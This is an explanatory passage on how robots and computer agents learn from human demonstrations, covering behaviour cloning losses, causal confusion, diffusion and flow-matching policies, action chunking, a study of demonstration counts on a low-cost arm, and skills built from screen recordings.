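Khalil and colleagues use the variances to estimate the missing stiffness. They invert the variance and rescale it to the robot's allowed stiffness range, so the arm is stiffest where the demonstrations agree most. If that range were 200 to 1,000 newtons per metre, a one-centimetre push would meet about 2 newtons of resistance in mid-air and 10 at the saucer. On three real tasks involving contact, their method succeeded more often than controllers with a fixed stiffness.

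Five demonstrations give only a rough estimate of how much a movement varies. Even if the movements follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With 30 demonstrations, the range narrows to about 0.8 to 1.3 times. *Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) used 30 demonstrations for each of seven simulated tasks and identified with 94% accuracy which movements the task constrained. Its method found, for example, that a peg has to line up with its hole, while a cube on a target can face any way. However, the demonstrations came from a program set to vary the free movements and preserve the critical ones. They therefore fit the method's assumption that variation marks a free movement, which is less certain to hold when people demonstrate.

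### When the variation misleads

Demonstrations can vary because objects in the room have moved. If the person moves the saucer 20 cm between recordings, the release point varies by 20 cm relative to the table, and a careless analyst would conclude that the landing spot is unimportant. But the release point still varies by only 2 mm relative to the saucer. Khalil et al. and Genua et al. both measure movements relative to objects for this reason.

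Agreement among demonstrations can also be misleading. *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory* found that the difference between tightly and loosely controlled parts of a movement shrinks with practice. A waiter who has set down thousands of cups may move each one along the same path out of habit, and a robot that treats that path as a requirement may be needlessly rigid.

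It is harder to tell indifference from neglect. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, imagine a person who carries coffee across a cluttered table and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. Her distance from a laptop varies, although she does care about the laptop. They describe the probability of a demonstration *τ* as

*P*(*τ*) ∝ exp(Σᵢ *β*ᵢ · *θ*ᵢ · *φ*ᵢ(*τ*))

where *φ*ᵢ is now a measured feature of the movement, such as its distance from the laptop, *θ*ᵢ is how much the person values that feature, and *β*ᵢ is how consistently she attended to it. If either *β*ᵢ or *θ*ᵢ is zero, the feature drops out of the formula. The recordings therefore look the same whether she was distracted or didn't care, an ambiguity that adds to the usual difficulty of inferring rewards.

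### A robot that asks about the laptop

Merker and colleagues solve this by having the robot ask about features the demonstrator may have neglected. It measures how much each feature varies and compares this with the variation for simulated demonstrators who either pursued or ignored that feature. A language model first removes features that most people would consider irrelevant, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then names the feature most likely to have been neglected, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests new demonstrations that address it. The learning algorithm gives the new demonstrations more weight on that feature and less on the others.

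In simulation, demonstrators first gave ten recordings that neglected one or two features, then up to five more. The targeted requests usually recovered the true preferences faster than requests about randomly chosen features.

The researchers also tested the requests on 12 people who guided a real arm by hand as it carried a mug. All of them knew that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, away from electronics and away from people. Each person taught under three conditions, with three demonstrations for each of two neglected features. In the first condition, the robot asked for demonstrations without explanation. In the second, it performed the task as it currently understood it and then asked. In the third, it named the feature.

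| Robot's request | Average change in reward | Workload (0–100) | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Performance of the task first | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature raised the reward by about 2% of the range between the worst and best available movements. The difference from the other two conditions was statistically significant, but the differences in workload and preference were not. After watching the robot, people often misjudged which feature it had failed to learn.

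Much of the gain came from the weighting, which was justified only when the robot had told people what to concentrate on. Without the weighting, demonstrations that followed an explanation changed the reward by −0.017. With the same weighting in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The researchers also arranged for the robot to name the right feature every time, so the study measures the value of a correct question, not how often a robot would ask one. The participants had moderate experience with robots. Because the method looks for features that vary, it would give the robot no basis for asking about one that never changed during the demonstrations.

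### The reason for an action

*CIVIL* (2025), a paper on teaching robots from images, describes a person teaching a robot to make coffee with a cup that always stands next to a bowl. She reaches for the cup, but the robot can locate it just as well by looking for the bowl. Both explanations fit every recording, and they lead to different actions only when somebody moves the bowl.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) made this problem widely known with a thought experiment about driving. A network learns to predict a driver's actions from a picture of the windscreen and dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light and ignore a pedestrian in the road. When the network drives on its own, the light comes on only after it brakes, so a network that relies on the light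 never starts braking. A network trained with the dashboard masked out would have to use the pedestrian to predict braking, and would drive better despite having less information.

The researchers then tested the idea on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They gave one network the ordinary input and another the same input plus the demonstrator's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. The previous action predicts the next one well but is seldom the reason for it. Networks given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, the extra information made a network better at predicting the demonstrator's actions in held-out recordings but worse at playing.

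De Haan and colleagues also reprint results by Wang and colleagues from a realistic driving game. Networks that saw the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator's actions better than networks that did not, but they drove only about half as far and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot between runs but were consistent with the other measures. These results show why a network needs to be tested by driving, even when its prediction error on recordings is low.

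As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then looked for the subset that contained only real causes. Because *n* inputs have 2ⁿ subsets, over a billion for the 30 inputs they used in Pong, they scored each input separately. The scoring required information that the original recordings lacked, either the rewards of trial runs or a demonstrator's answers about what she would do in selected situations. Trial runs worked within tens of attempts on the control tasks, while questions to the demonstrator were ineffective on the Atari games.

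Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, disputed the diagnosis. They argued that the networks in these experiments received every relevant variable, so no hidden cause could have misled them, and that plain imitation would learn the right rule from unlimited recordings of every situation. They attributed the errors to limited data or too simple a model, made worse by feedback. If a car brakes by mistake, its next input shows that it has just braked, so it brakes again. Some of de Haan and colleagues' networks caught up when they had more demonstrations, which fits this account. Spencer and colleagues accepted, however, that hidden causes would do harm even with unlimited data.

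The disagreement matters more for choosing a remedy than for the warning itself, and later research has mostly addressed particular forms of the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets policies that repeat their own last action, without using trial runs. *GABRIL* (2025) uses a record of where the demonstrator was looking, which gives a little information about why they acted as they did. Newer policies are still vulnerable. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) reports inducing the problem in a two-armed robot by leaving six irrelevant cubes in fixed places during training. Changing the type of human input does not necessarily help either. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which learning from people's choices between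 pairs of movements led to the same confusion, even with many choices.

### Recovery from mistakes

A person who always lands the cup in the middle of the saucer never shows what to do when it catches on the rim, just as Pomerleau's careful drivers never showed the network how to return to the middle of the road. Spencer and colleagues point out that the learner has effectively no way to recover from a situation the demonstrator never visits, so one small error can lead to others.

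More demonstrations by the same expert may add almost nothing here. A clumsier person's recordings might show a rim catching and a second attempt, so a filter that discards the jerkiest recordings could remove the only examples of recovery along with the wasted motion.

### What only the demonstrator knew

Sometimes the demonstrator acts on information that the learner will never have, a mismatch known as the imitation gap. This happened when a carton blocked the robot's cameras but not the view of the Maniformer team's operators.

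Suppose one cup in five is full, and the demonstrator, who filled them, carries full cups slowly and empty ones fast. The robot's camera shows only the outside of each cup. If the robot reproduces her mix of speeds, it carries four cups in five fast regardless of what is in them, so on 16% of trips (0.2 × 0.8) it carries a full cup fast, which she never does. More recordings of the same kind would only make the robot's estimate of the mix more exact. A wrist sensor that registers each cup's weight would provide the missing information.

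The robot does even worse if the circumstances change. In a café where four cups in five are full, it would rush with a full cup on 64% of trips. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a similar decline in a simulated recommendation system. The agent learned from 100 recordings of an optimal policy that had acted on information missing from the recordings. It scored optimally while the hidden circumstances kept the same distribution, but its score fell as that distribution shifted.

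### Accidents that never happened

A careful person carrying a cup doesn't spill, so recordings of her demonstrations contain no spills. They show where the cup went, but not which other movements would have been dangerous and which merely unnecessary. If she always passes to the right of a laptop, the left side may be forbidden, or just a longer route.

The largest tilt in the recordings is also a poor estimate of the limit. In a cup with an inside radius of 4 cm, coffee 3 cm below the brim starts to spill at a tilt of about 37 degrees, and coffee 1 cm below the brim starts to spill at about 14 degrees. If the person never tilts the cup beyond 20 degrees and the robot adopts 20 as its limit, that limit is stricter than necessary for the lower fill level and too lax for the higher one.

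How much a spill matters also depends on the place. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) notes that spilled liquid is a serious hazard in an older adult's house but may be less of one on an industrial site. Yet the arm could make the same movements in both places, and neither recording would show a fall that the spill might cause later. The paper adds that there is no general agreement on what makes an imitation policy safe, and that designers often write the limits by hand or define safety for a single task.

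Ahmed and colleagues avoid the need for such limits by defining safety as staying in a region where the policy performs at its best. The definition is usable for many tasks, but it makes safety depend on how success is defined. If success means only that the cup reaches the saucer, a robot can spill coffee on the floor and still meet the definition.

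## How recordings become a policy by behaviour cloning

The most direct way to turn recordings into a policy is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation. ALVINN learned to steer from a human driver this way in 1991, and *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) still calls it the dominant approach to teaching robots manipulation. The networks are now far larger, and most predict a sequence of actions at a time, but the principle is the same.

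### Pairs, loss and loop

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) taught an SO-101, a robot arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars, to pick up a green felt ball and put it in a basket while two red balls lay on the table. An operator moved a second arm by hand, and the robot copied its joint positions. A camera facing the table and another on the gripper each took 30 pictures a second.

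The software cuts every recording into pairs (*o*ₜ, *a*ₜ). For this arm, *o*ₜ contains two camera images and six joint positions, and *a*ₜ contains the six joint positions that the operator commanded at that moment. The 200 demonstrations, which lasted 17 seconds on average, gave 102,792 pairs. In the simplest version of behaviour cloning, the algorithm shuffles the pairs and treats each as a separate example.

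It also needs a loss, a number that says how badly the policy's predictions match the recorded actions. With squared error, the loss is

*L*(*π*) = average over all pairs of ‖*π*(*o*ₜ) − *a*ₜ‖²

If the operator commanded an elbow angle of 30 degrees, and the policy predicts 32 and gets the other joints right, that pair contributes 4. The alternative is log-loss, for policies that give a probability to every possible action:

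*L*(*π*) = average over all pairs of −log *π*(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ)

A policy that gives the operator's action a probability of 0.9 has a log-loss of 0.11 for that pair, and one that gives it 0.01 has a log-loss of 4.6. If the probabilities form a bell curve of fixed width around a single predicted action, the policy with the lowest log-loss also has the lowest squared error.

To train the network, a computer draws a small batch of examples and calculates the loss. It works out whether slightly increasing each of the network's weights would raise or lower the loss, then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Cowling repeated this 100,000 times for one of the policies, ACT, with eight examples in each batch. Training used each frame about 130 times when there were 12 demonstrations and about eight times when there were 200.

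After training, the weights stay fixed and the policy runs in a loop. The robot reads its cameras and joints, the network computes an action, and the motors carry it out. Nobody supplies a correct action any more, and what the cameras show now depends on the policy's previous actions, so small errors can compound.

### An average of left and right

Squared error has a well-known defect. Suppose a carton 12 cm wide stands between the gripper and the basket. Half the demonstrators swing 10 cm to the left of its centre and half swing 10 cm to the right, and nothing in the observation indicates which way a demonstrator will go. Let *p* be the sideways position that the policy predicts, with left negative. Its expected loss is

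½(*p* + 10)² + ½(*p* − 10)² = *p*² + 100

The loss is lowest at *p* = 0, the middle of the carton, so the policy that minimises it hits the carton every time. A policy that always passed on the left, as half the demonstrators did, would never touch the carton, but its loss would be 200, twice the minimum.

More demonstrations of the same kind do not help, because they only make the estimate of the average more precise. A modest majority does not help either. If 60% of people go left, the best prediction moves to 2 cm left of centre, which is still a collision. Absolute error does a little better, because with a 60% majority its minimum jumps to the majority's side. With an even split, however, every position between −10 and 10 has the same loss, including those that hit the carton.

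Log-loss prevents the collision only if the policy can give high probability to two separate actions, which a single bell curve can't do. A policy that divides the sideways positions into one-centimetre bins can put half its probability on each side and none in the middle, then draw one of the two at random. But a robot that draws again 30 times a second may keep switching sides in front of the carton. While the view hardly changes, five independent draws all fall on the same side only one time in 16, so it is better to choose a whole path at once.

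### From noise to a sequence of actions

Chi and colleagues introduced Diffusion Policy in 2023. It borrows a technique from image generators and applies it to sequences of actions.

For each training example, the software takes the next stretch of recorded actions, *A*, and spoils it with random noise *n* of strength *σ*. Leaving out some rescaling, the network receives

*A*_σ = *A* + *σ* · *n*

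together with the observation and the value of *σ*, and learns to recover the clean sequence by minimising the squared error between its answer and *A*. Many versions predict the noise instead, which comes to the same thing, since subtracting the noise gives back the actions.

At run time there is no recorded sequence to add noise to, so the policy starts from pure noise. The network estimates the clean sequence, and the software moves the noisy sequence partway towards that estimate, lowers *σ*, and runs the network again. After several rounds, the noise has become a usable movement.

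The network still minimises squared error, so it may seem odd that it doesn't steer into the carton. The difference is that it now sees a noisy version of one particular path, which contains a hint about the side. For two equally common paths at −10 and +10, and a noisy position *x*, the best estimate works out as

10 · tanh(10*x* / *σ*²)

Suppose *x* is 2 cm to the right. At a noise strength of 20, the estimate is 0.5 cm, almost the middle. At 5 it is 6.6 cm, and at 2 it is 10 cm, which is as far as the people who went right moved. The early rounds barely favour either side, and the later ones amplify whatever slight lean the random start happened to have, which could also have been to the left.

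SmolVLA and π0.5, two other policies that Cowling tested, use a relative of diffusion called flow matching. Training mixes a recorded sequence *A* with noise *n* to get *t* · *A* + (1 − *t*) · *n*, and the network learns to predict the direction from noise to recording, *A* − *n*. To produce a movement, the policy starts with pure noise at *t* = 0 and follows the predicted direction in short steps until *t* = 1. Ten steps were enough for π0.5.

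ACT, which Zhao and colleagues also introduced in 2023, instead uses a second network during training to compress the recorded actions into a short code, so that the main network can learn to go left with one code and right with another. At run time there are no recorded actions to compress, so ACT uses a fixed code, which gives one way of doing the task. This method separates the alternatives only as far as the code has captured the difference between them.

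### Action chunking in practice

ACT is short for Action Chunking with Transformers, and all four of Cowling's policies use action chunking. ACT predicted 100 actions at a time, and the arm carried out all 100 over 3.3 seconds before the network processed new camera images. SmolVLA and π0.5 each predicted 50 actions and used all of them. Diffusion Policy predicted 48 but used only the first 24 before making a new prediction.

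ACT then makes five or six decisions in a 17-second task instead of more than 500, so errors have fewer chances to compound. But for most of the task, the arm is carrying out a plan made earlier. If somebody nudges the ball just after ACT has observed the scene, the gripper may keep moving towards the old position for another three seconds.

The commanded joint angles also jump where one chunk ends and the next begins. Cowling found that for ACT this jump fell from 4.6 degrees with 12 demonstrations to 2.3 with 200. The arm had to wait while the network computed the next chunk, for about 0.01 seconds with ACT and 0.17 with the much larger π0.5, which lost about a tenth of its control steps to these waits.

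Chunk length may also have affected whether some policies moved at all. The operator usually paused before starting, for a median of 2.8 seconds. Diffusion Policy learned the pause, and the arm never started moving in 106 of 110 runs. After Cowling cut the pauses from the recordings and retrained the policy, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150 runs. With SmolVLA, trained on the uncut recordings, the arm failed to start in 94 of 200 runs.

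One explanation for the freezing is that 48 or 50 actions cover only about 1.6 seconds. Most demonstrations open with the arm still for at least that long, so a policy that copies them perfectly holds still, sees the same view and holds still again. ACT's chunk is long enough to include the start of the movement, and ACT always started. But π0.5 also predicts 50 actions and never froze, so chunk length can't fully explain the problem, as Cowling acknowledges. In any case, the fix was simple enough for a non-expert, who could apply it by starting the recording with the arm already moving.

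### Policies that start from other robots' data

ACT and Diffusion Policy learn a task almost from scratch, using only an image encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs, whereas a vision-language-action model starts with far more prior training. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) dates the turning point to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model that could also read images and had been trained to produce robot actions directly.

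To build a model such as π0.5, developers start with a vision-language model that has learned from images and text, and attach a smaller network, the action expert, that produces movements. They then train the combined model on recordings from many robots and tasks. A user can then fine-tune it by continuing the training on her own demonstrations. The model receives camera images, joint positions and an instruction such as "pick up the green ball", and its loss still compares predicted actions with recorded ones.

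Fine-tuning requires decisions that non-experts are poorly equipped to make. Cowling first adapted π0.5 with a popular memory-saving method that adds a small set of new weights, 0.07% of the model, and leaves the original weights unchanged. The arm succeeded in 4 of 110 runs. When heWhole action expert was trained instead, on the same demonstrations and for the same number of steps, the arm succeeded in 130 of 200. The memory-saving method may only have needed different settings, since one model trained this way at ten times the learning rate succeeded in 5 of 10 runs. Still, someone who had tried only the first setup could easily have blamed their demonstrations.

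Companies now sell this step as a service. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced in October that customers could upload recordings, fine-tune its latest models on the company's computers and run the result over the internet. Customers test the model on their own robot and use its failures to decide what to demonstrate next. After four days of this process, one customer, the robot maker Almond, had its arm smoothing the edges of spacers for its own assembly.

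Physical Intelligence's π0.7 also learns from poor recordings. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, each demonstration in its training data is labelled for speed and quality, so developers can keep slow or failed attempts. This reduces the need for the filters on path length and jerk that other researchers use. π0.7 folded T-shirts successfully 80% of the time on a pair of industrial arms for which the company had collected no folding data, about as well as experienced operators did on their first try with those arms.

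Observers disagree about how far such models can go beyond their data. π0.7 failed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer unaided but succeeded when a person coached it step by step. The company counts this as recombining known skills, because it found only two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from a public dataset that it considers quite different. The Decoder watched the public recordings and saw an arm open an air fryer drawer and put a bottle in it, which is nearly the same task. How far the models generalise affects whether a user's own unusual task will need five demonstrations or five hundred.

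Google DeepMind's models are the other leading family. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presented a model in July that controls a humanoid robot from feet to fingertips. Its success rate varies widely by task. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists 92% for unscrewing a light bulb and 36% for screwing one in, both with the same five-fingered hands. With a simpler gripper, the model reached 89.6% on precise insertion. Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that an offline version can adapt to a new robot body in a few hours with fewer than 200 examples. In November the company replaced the flagship with a model that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls its most capable vision-language-action model.

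### How many demonstrations a task needs

Cowling tried to answer this for one task. One operator recorded 225 demonstrations, 25 of which were not used for training. The other 200 formed nested sets, so every larger set included the 12 demonstrations in the smallest. Cowling tested each trained policy on the same ten arrangements of the balls, with 30 seconds to get the green one into the basket. Including side experiments, Cowling scored 1,340 runs.

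| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5, whole action expert trained | SmolVLA | Diffusion Policy, pauses cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
| 25 | 11 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 6 of 20 |
| 50 | 18 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 25 of 50 |
| 100 | 37 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 6 of 30 |
| 200 | 35 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 12 of 30 |

*Runs in which the green ball reached the basket in time.*

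Pretraining made a great difference when demonstrations were scarce. With 12 demonstrations, the pretrained π0.5 got its gripper to the ball in 27 of 40 runs, while ACT usually closed its gripper on empty air. With 25 or 50, ACT mostly reached the ball but often lost its grip, and with 100 it rarely missed or dropped the ball. π0.5 kept dropping the ball or knocking it away however many demonstrations it had.

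A hundred demonstrations of this length contain less than half an hour of recorded movement, so one person can record them in an afternoon, including putting the balls back each time. Cowling recommends fine-tuning a pretrained model if there are fewer than about 50 demonstrations, and trying ACT before any larger model if there are 100 or more.

The results in these curves are harder to interpret for large datasets than for small ones. Every policy trained for the same number of steps regardless of dataset size, so a policy with 12 demonstrations trained on each frame about 17 times as often as one with 200. π0.5 trained on each frame of the largest set only about twice, so its results may have levelled off because it had too little training, rather than because extra demonstrations didn't help. The tests were also noisy. When the same trained policy was run twice on the same ten arrangements,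 the number of successes differed by two on average. The balls were always placed within the area that the demonstrations had covered.

Outside that area, results can drop sharply. The blogger tzedonn, in a guide for first-timers, suggests expecting success 70 to 80% of the time when the object, its position and the lighting match the training data, and 10 to 30% when they don't. tzedonn estimates that training costs about $1.40 in rented computing for ACT and $10 for π0.5, so for most hobbyists the demonstrations are the larger burden.

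Learning many tasks at once takes more demonstrations. Dreczkowski and colleagues calculate that three earlier systems needed an average of 175 to 250 demonstrations per task, and cite an estimate of about 8,000 for complicated work with two arms. But varied demonstrations can reduce the number needed. In their own experiments, an ordinary cloned policy did about as well after 150 demonstrations spread over 50 tasks as after 600 demonstrations of 12 tasks. Lin and colleagues, whose work Cowling summarises, likewise found that the variety of surroundings and objects mattered more than the number of demonstrations in each. Someone with an hour to record demonstrations with a mug is probably better off changing the mug, its position and the lighting than repeating the same movement.

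Pretraining on video may further reduce the data required. The company mimic robotics builds its FLUX-mimic model on a video generator, on the theory that a network that can predict what happens next in a video has already learned a good deal of physics. In a press release, the company says a new task needs as little as 30 minutes of data, compared with 30 hours or more for earlier approaches, though this is the best case and depends on the task's difficulty. Physical Intelligence reports needing under nine hours of data for most of a set of deliberately hard household tasks, but says the resulting policies were often inconsistent.

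### One demonstration

The idea of a robot learning from a single demonstration predates these models. *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (2017) trained a network on pairs of demonstrations of the same task. The network took one demonstration as input and learned to predict the actions in the other, so that it could later work out how to do a new task from a single recording.

Dreczkowski and colleagues' system, MT3, needs only one demonstration per task because it stores demonstrations and looks them up instead of training a policy on them. The demonstrator first moves the gripper to a suitable starting point near the object, then records the part that needs care, such as pulling the zip of a handbag.

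Given a new request, MT3 narrows its store to demonstrations of the same skill, using the words of the request. A depth camera supplies the shape and position of the object, and the system picks the stored demonstration whose object matches best. It then estimates the movement *M*, a rotation plus a shift, that would carry the object from where it lay in the demonstration to where it lies now. Applying the same movement to the gripper gives

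new starting pose = *M* · demonstrated starting pose

A motion planner moves the gripper to the starting pose, and the robot then replays the recorded velocities in the gripper's frame of reference. If the object is new, MT3 treats it as the one in the demonstration. This works surprisingly often, because people grip most mugs in much the same way.

Dreczkowski and colleagues recorded 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 tasks, involving 402 objects, in 17 hours, or about a minute each. They tested each task twice, with clutter on the table, changing light and the object turned by up to 45 degrees. The robot succeeded in 78.25% of these tests, and in 68% of tests on 100 further tasks with objects it had no demonstration for. In a smaller comparison, MT3 with three demonstrations per task beat every cloned policy, including those with 50. However, the cloned policy that learned whole movements was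 catching up quickly at 50 demonstrations, and the researchers expect it to overtake MT3 with enough data.

MT3 is in some ways a return to the guiding of the 1980s, but it uses a camera to move the recorded path to the right place. As with guiding, once the replay begins, the robot can't detect that the plug has missed the socket or that the cloth has bunched up. The system sometimes failed to detect a kettle's spout and approached the kettle back to front. The tests didn't include obstacles in the path of the movement, which a replay would hit.

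MT3's advantage for assurance is that a user can see on a screen how it has lined up the old object with the new one, and stop the robot before it moves if they don't match. The movement near the object is then the one somebody demonstrated. A cloned network doesn't let the user check its reasoning beforehand, and may produce a movement that nobody made.

### Demonstrations by computer

Another way to reduce the demonstrator's work is to generate more training data from a single recording. *Real2Render2Real* (2025) starts from a scan of the objects and one video of a person doing a task. Software renders many images of a robot doing the same task in randomly varied surroundings and pairs each image with the robot's action. *Scaling Single Human Demonstrations for Imitation Learning using Generative Foundational Models* (2026) replaces the scan with a generative model that builds 3D versions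 of the objects from the video. A scripted program then performs the task in simulation with the objects in random places. The "expert" that the policy copies is this program, which works from the person's example.

Some systems need no person to show the task. MolmoBot, from the research institute Ai2, learned only in simulation and can pick things up, open drawers and operate doors on real robots. The Decoder's *Ai2 releases new robotics models trained entirely in simulation* describes a companion collection of over 230,000 indoor scenes. Ai2 credits sheer variety for the transfer to real rooms. Cléo, an agent from December 2026, trains robot policies in simulation without human demonstrations of the task.

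Synthetic demonstrations also have diminishing returns. For FetchMan, a method for teaching a humanoid to walk up to an object and grasp it, adding more of them eventually brought little improvement, so training switched to reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises for a reward. The real robot then succeeded in 73.3% of trials, according to Techno-Science's *This robot learned in 150,000 virtual worlds before acting for real*.

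General-purpose AI models can also direct a robot by writing code, with no demonstrations and only a little practice. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports a November 2026 test of nine such models on a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71 out of 100 and played a toy piano perfectly. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models got a total of five dishes into the rack, and none put any laundry in the washing machine. They were persistently weak at grasping, which people find easy to show but hard to describe.

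### What the loss measures

A cloned policy's loss measures how closely its predictions match the demonstrator's actions, averaged over all the recorded frames. It has no term for whether the ball reaches the basket. In Cowling's study, the basket and the 30-second limit counted only when the operator scored the runs. Two of the policies received an instruction to ignore the red balls, but it was only another input for predicting actions, and training did not penalise picking up the wrong ball.

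Averaging the loss over frames also gives little weight to decisive moments, such as letting go of the ball. An arm that copies the operator's pause at the start is accurate on every frame it sees but never reaches the ball. It is still an open question whether these policies tend to succeed more often when their loss on unseen recordings is low, and Cowling has kept the 25 unused demonstrations to study it.

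Squared error also leaves out limits on what the policy may do. Suppose a demonstrator carries a cup past somebody's hand with two centimetres to spare. A policy that errs by two centimetres towards the hand touches it, but has the same squared error as one that errs by two centimetres away from it. Raising the penalty for all errors would not separate the two policies. Someone would have to tell the algorithm that the hand is there and that touching it is worse.

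People who build robot systems therefore add goals and limits by other means. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes ENPIRE, a project in which AI agents train policies on real robot arms and choose between behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning. Before training begins, an agent sets safety boundaries and writes a test for success, with some human feedback and a few minutes of video of good and bad attempts. Google DeepMind pairs its action model with a separate reasoning model that can halt the robot when people come near, according to Dutchcowboys. This works only if the reasoning model detects people in time, however faithfully the action model copies its demonstrator.

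## How a screen recording becomes a task for a computer agent

An office worker can now show a computer how to do a task, much as a demonstrator shows a robot how to handle a mug. Software records her screen while she does the job, and an AI model turns the recording into a *skill*, a set of written instructions. When she asks for the job again, an agent that can operate her mouse, keyboard and programs uses the skill as a guide to do it. OpenAI released a feature of this kind, Record & Replay, on 18 June 2026, according to the blog article *Record and Replay* (2026). In July, Anthropic added "Record a skill" to Cowork, the part of its Claude app that carries out tasks, and Android Authority reported that it was rolling out to Pro, Max and Team subscribers.

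These features give a general-purpose model the skill as text to read before it acts, so one recording can be enough. Behaviour cloning would instead train a network on the recording.

### Recording and review

OpenAI's agent Codex records the user's actions and the contents of her windows until she stops the recording. It then drafts a skill covering when to use the workflow, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to verify the result. According to OpenAI's *Record & Replay* documentation, she can ask for changes to the draft. To run the skill, she starts a new conversation and supplies whatever has changed, such as the dates. The agent may work through the screen, a browser or a plugin, so it won't necessarily do the task the way she did.

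Anthropic's feature records the screen, clicks and typing for up to about ten minutes, along with the user's voice unless she mutes the microphone. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* recommends talking while working, because the screen alone doesn't show why someone skips a step or how she chooses between two options. Claude then proposes a new skill or a change to an existing one, and the user can read the text before saving it.

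The skill is a text file that opens with a name and a short description. Claude uses the description to decide when to apply the skill, so a careless description could lead it to apply the wrong instructions to a job, even if every step is correct. People can read the file without knowing how to program, but noticing that a rule is missing is harder.

### A monthly expense report

Filing expenses is one of the examples in OpenAI's *Introducing Record & Replay*. Suppose an employee records herself filing her September expenses. She opens a folder of receipts, creates a report in the company's portal, and enters a date, an amount and a category for each receipt. She attaches the files, looks over the page and clicks Submit.

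| Part of the job | Visible in the recording | Left to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Period | She claims for 1 to 30 September | Whether late receipts from August belong here too |
| File names | 2026-09-14_taxi_18.40.pdf | Whether every receipt will follow this pattern |
| Field order | Date, amount, category, receipt | Whether the portal requires this order |
| Category | She chooses "Local transport" for a taxi | Whether a taxi to the airport counts as "Business travel" |
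| Missing receipt | Nothing, because she had them all | Whether to omit the expense, ask her or attach a declaration |
| Submission | She clicks Submit | What she checked by eye beforehand |

A general-purpose model can fill some of these gaps with common sense, but it may choose a sensible rule for categories that differs from her company's. OpenAI advises users to say beforehand which inputs will vary and to add hidden preferences afterwards, such as default values and decision points. Narration helps in the same way, but both depend on her thinking to explain cases that don't occur in the recording, such as a missing receipt.

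### Macros

A macro records clicks and keystrokes and replays them on request. In October, it would enter September's dates and amounts unless someone had marked them as values to change. The employee can inspect every step, but one like "click at (886, 1068)" is hard to interpret. The macro sends the same inputs in the same order each time, but their effects can differ. Li, Hultquist and colleagues (2025) note in *Instruction Agent* that such scripts break when an update moves a button, someone resizes a window or a pop-up appears.

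More careful recording and replay can prevent some of these failures. In *AppAgent-Claw* (2026), a person or an agent reviews the recorded steps and confirms which typed text can safely change. During replay, the software locates each target on the screen and checks the effect of each action before starting the next. But the sequence of actions stays fixed, so it still has no step for handling a missing receipt.

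### Programs from examples

Program synthesis starts from examples of inputs and the outputs the user wants. It searches a small programming language for a program *P* such that

*P*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for every example *i*

where *x*ᵢ is an input and *y*ᵢ is the output the user gave for it. FlashFill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013, does this for text in spreadsheets. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, describes the method behind it. For each example, the algorithm finds the programs in its language that turn the input into the output. It can store a huge number of them compactly because it works out separately how to produce each piece of the output. It then keeps the programs that fit all the examples, adding if-then conditions when one formula can't cover every case, and ranks the survivors, with simpler and more general programs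 first.

Suppose the employee wants the amounts from her file names and gives one example, 18.40 for the September taxi. Three of the many programs that fit are:

| Program | 2026-09-14_taxi_18.40.pdf | 2026-10-03_hotel_126.00.pdf |
|---|---|---|
| Text between the second underscore and ".pdf" | 18.40 | 126.00 |
| The five characters before ".pdf" | 18.40 | 26.00 |
| Characters 17 to 21 | 18.40 | _126. |

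All three provably reproduce her example. Anyone would notice the mistake in the bottom row, but 26.00 looks plausible and would cost her 100.

Human experts make the same kind of mistake. Gulwani describes a request on an Excel help forum to extract codes such as 865-000-0000 from longer lines. An expert first suggested taking the 12 characters after a closing bracket, which failed on a line without one. The next suggestion was to take the text around the first hyphen, which would give "EDA-MARY 100" on a line containing "GEDA-MARY 100MG". Only the third, which matched the pattern of the code itself, worked on the whole spreadsheet.

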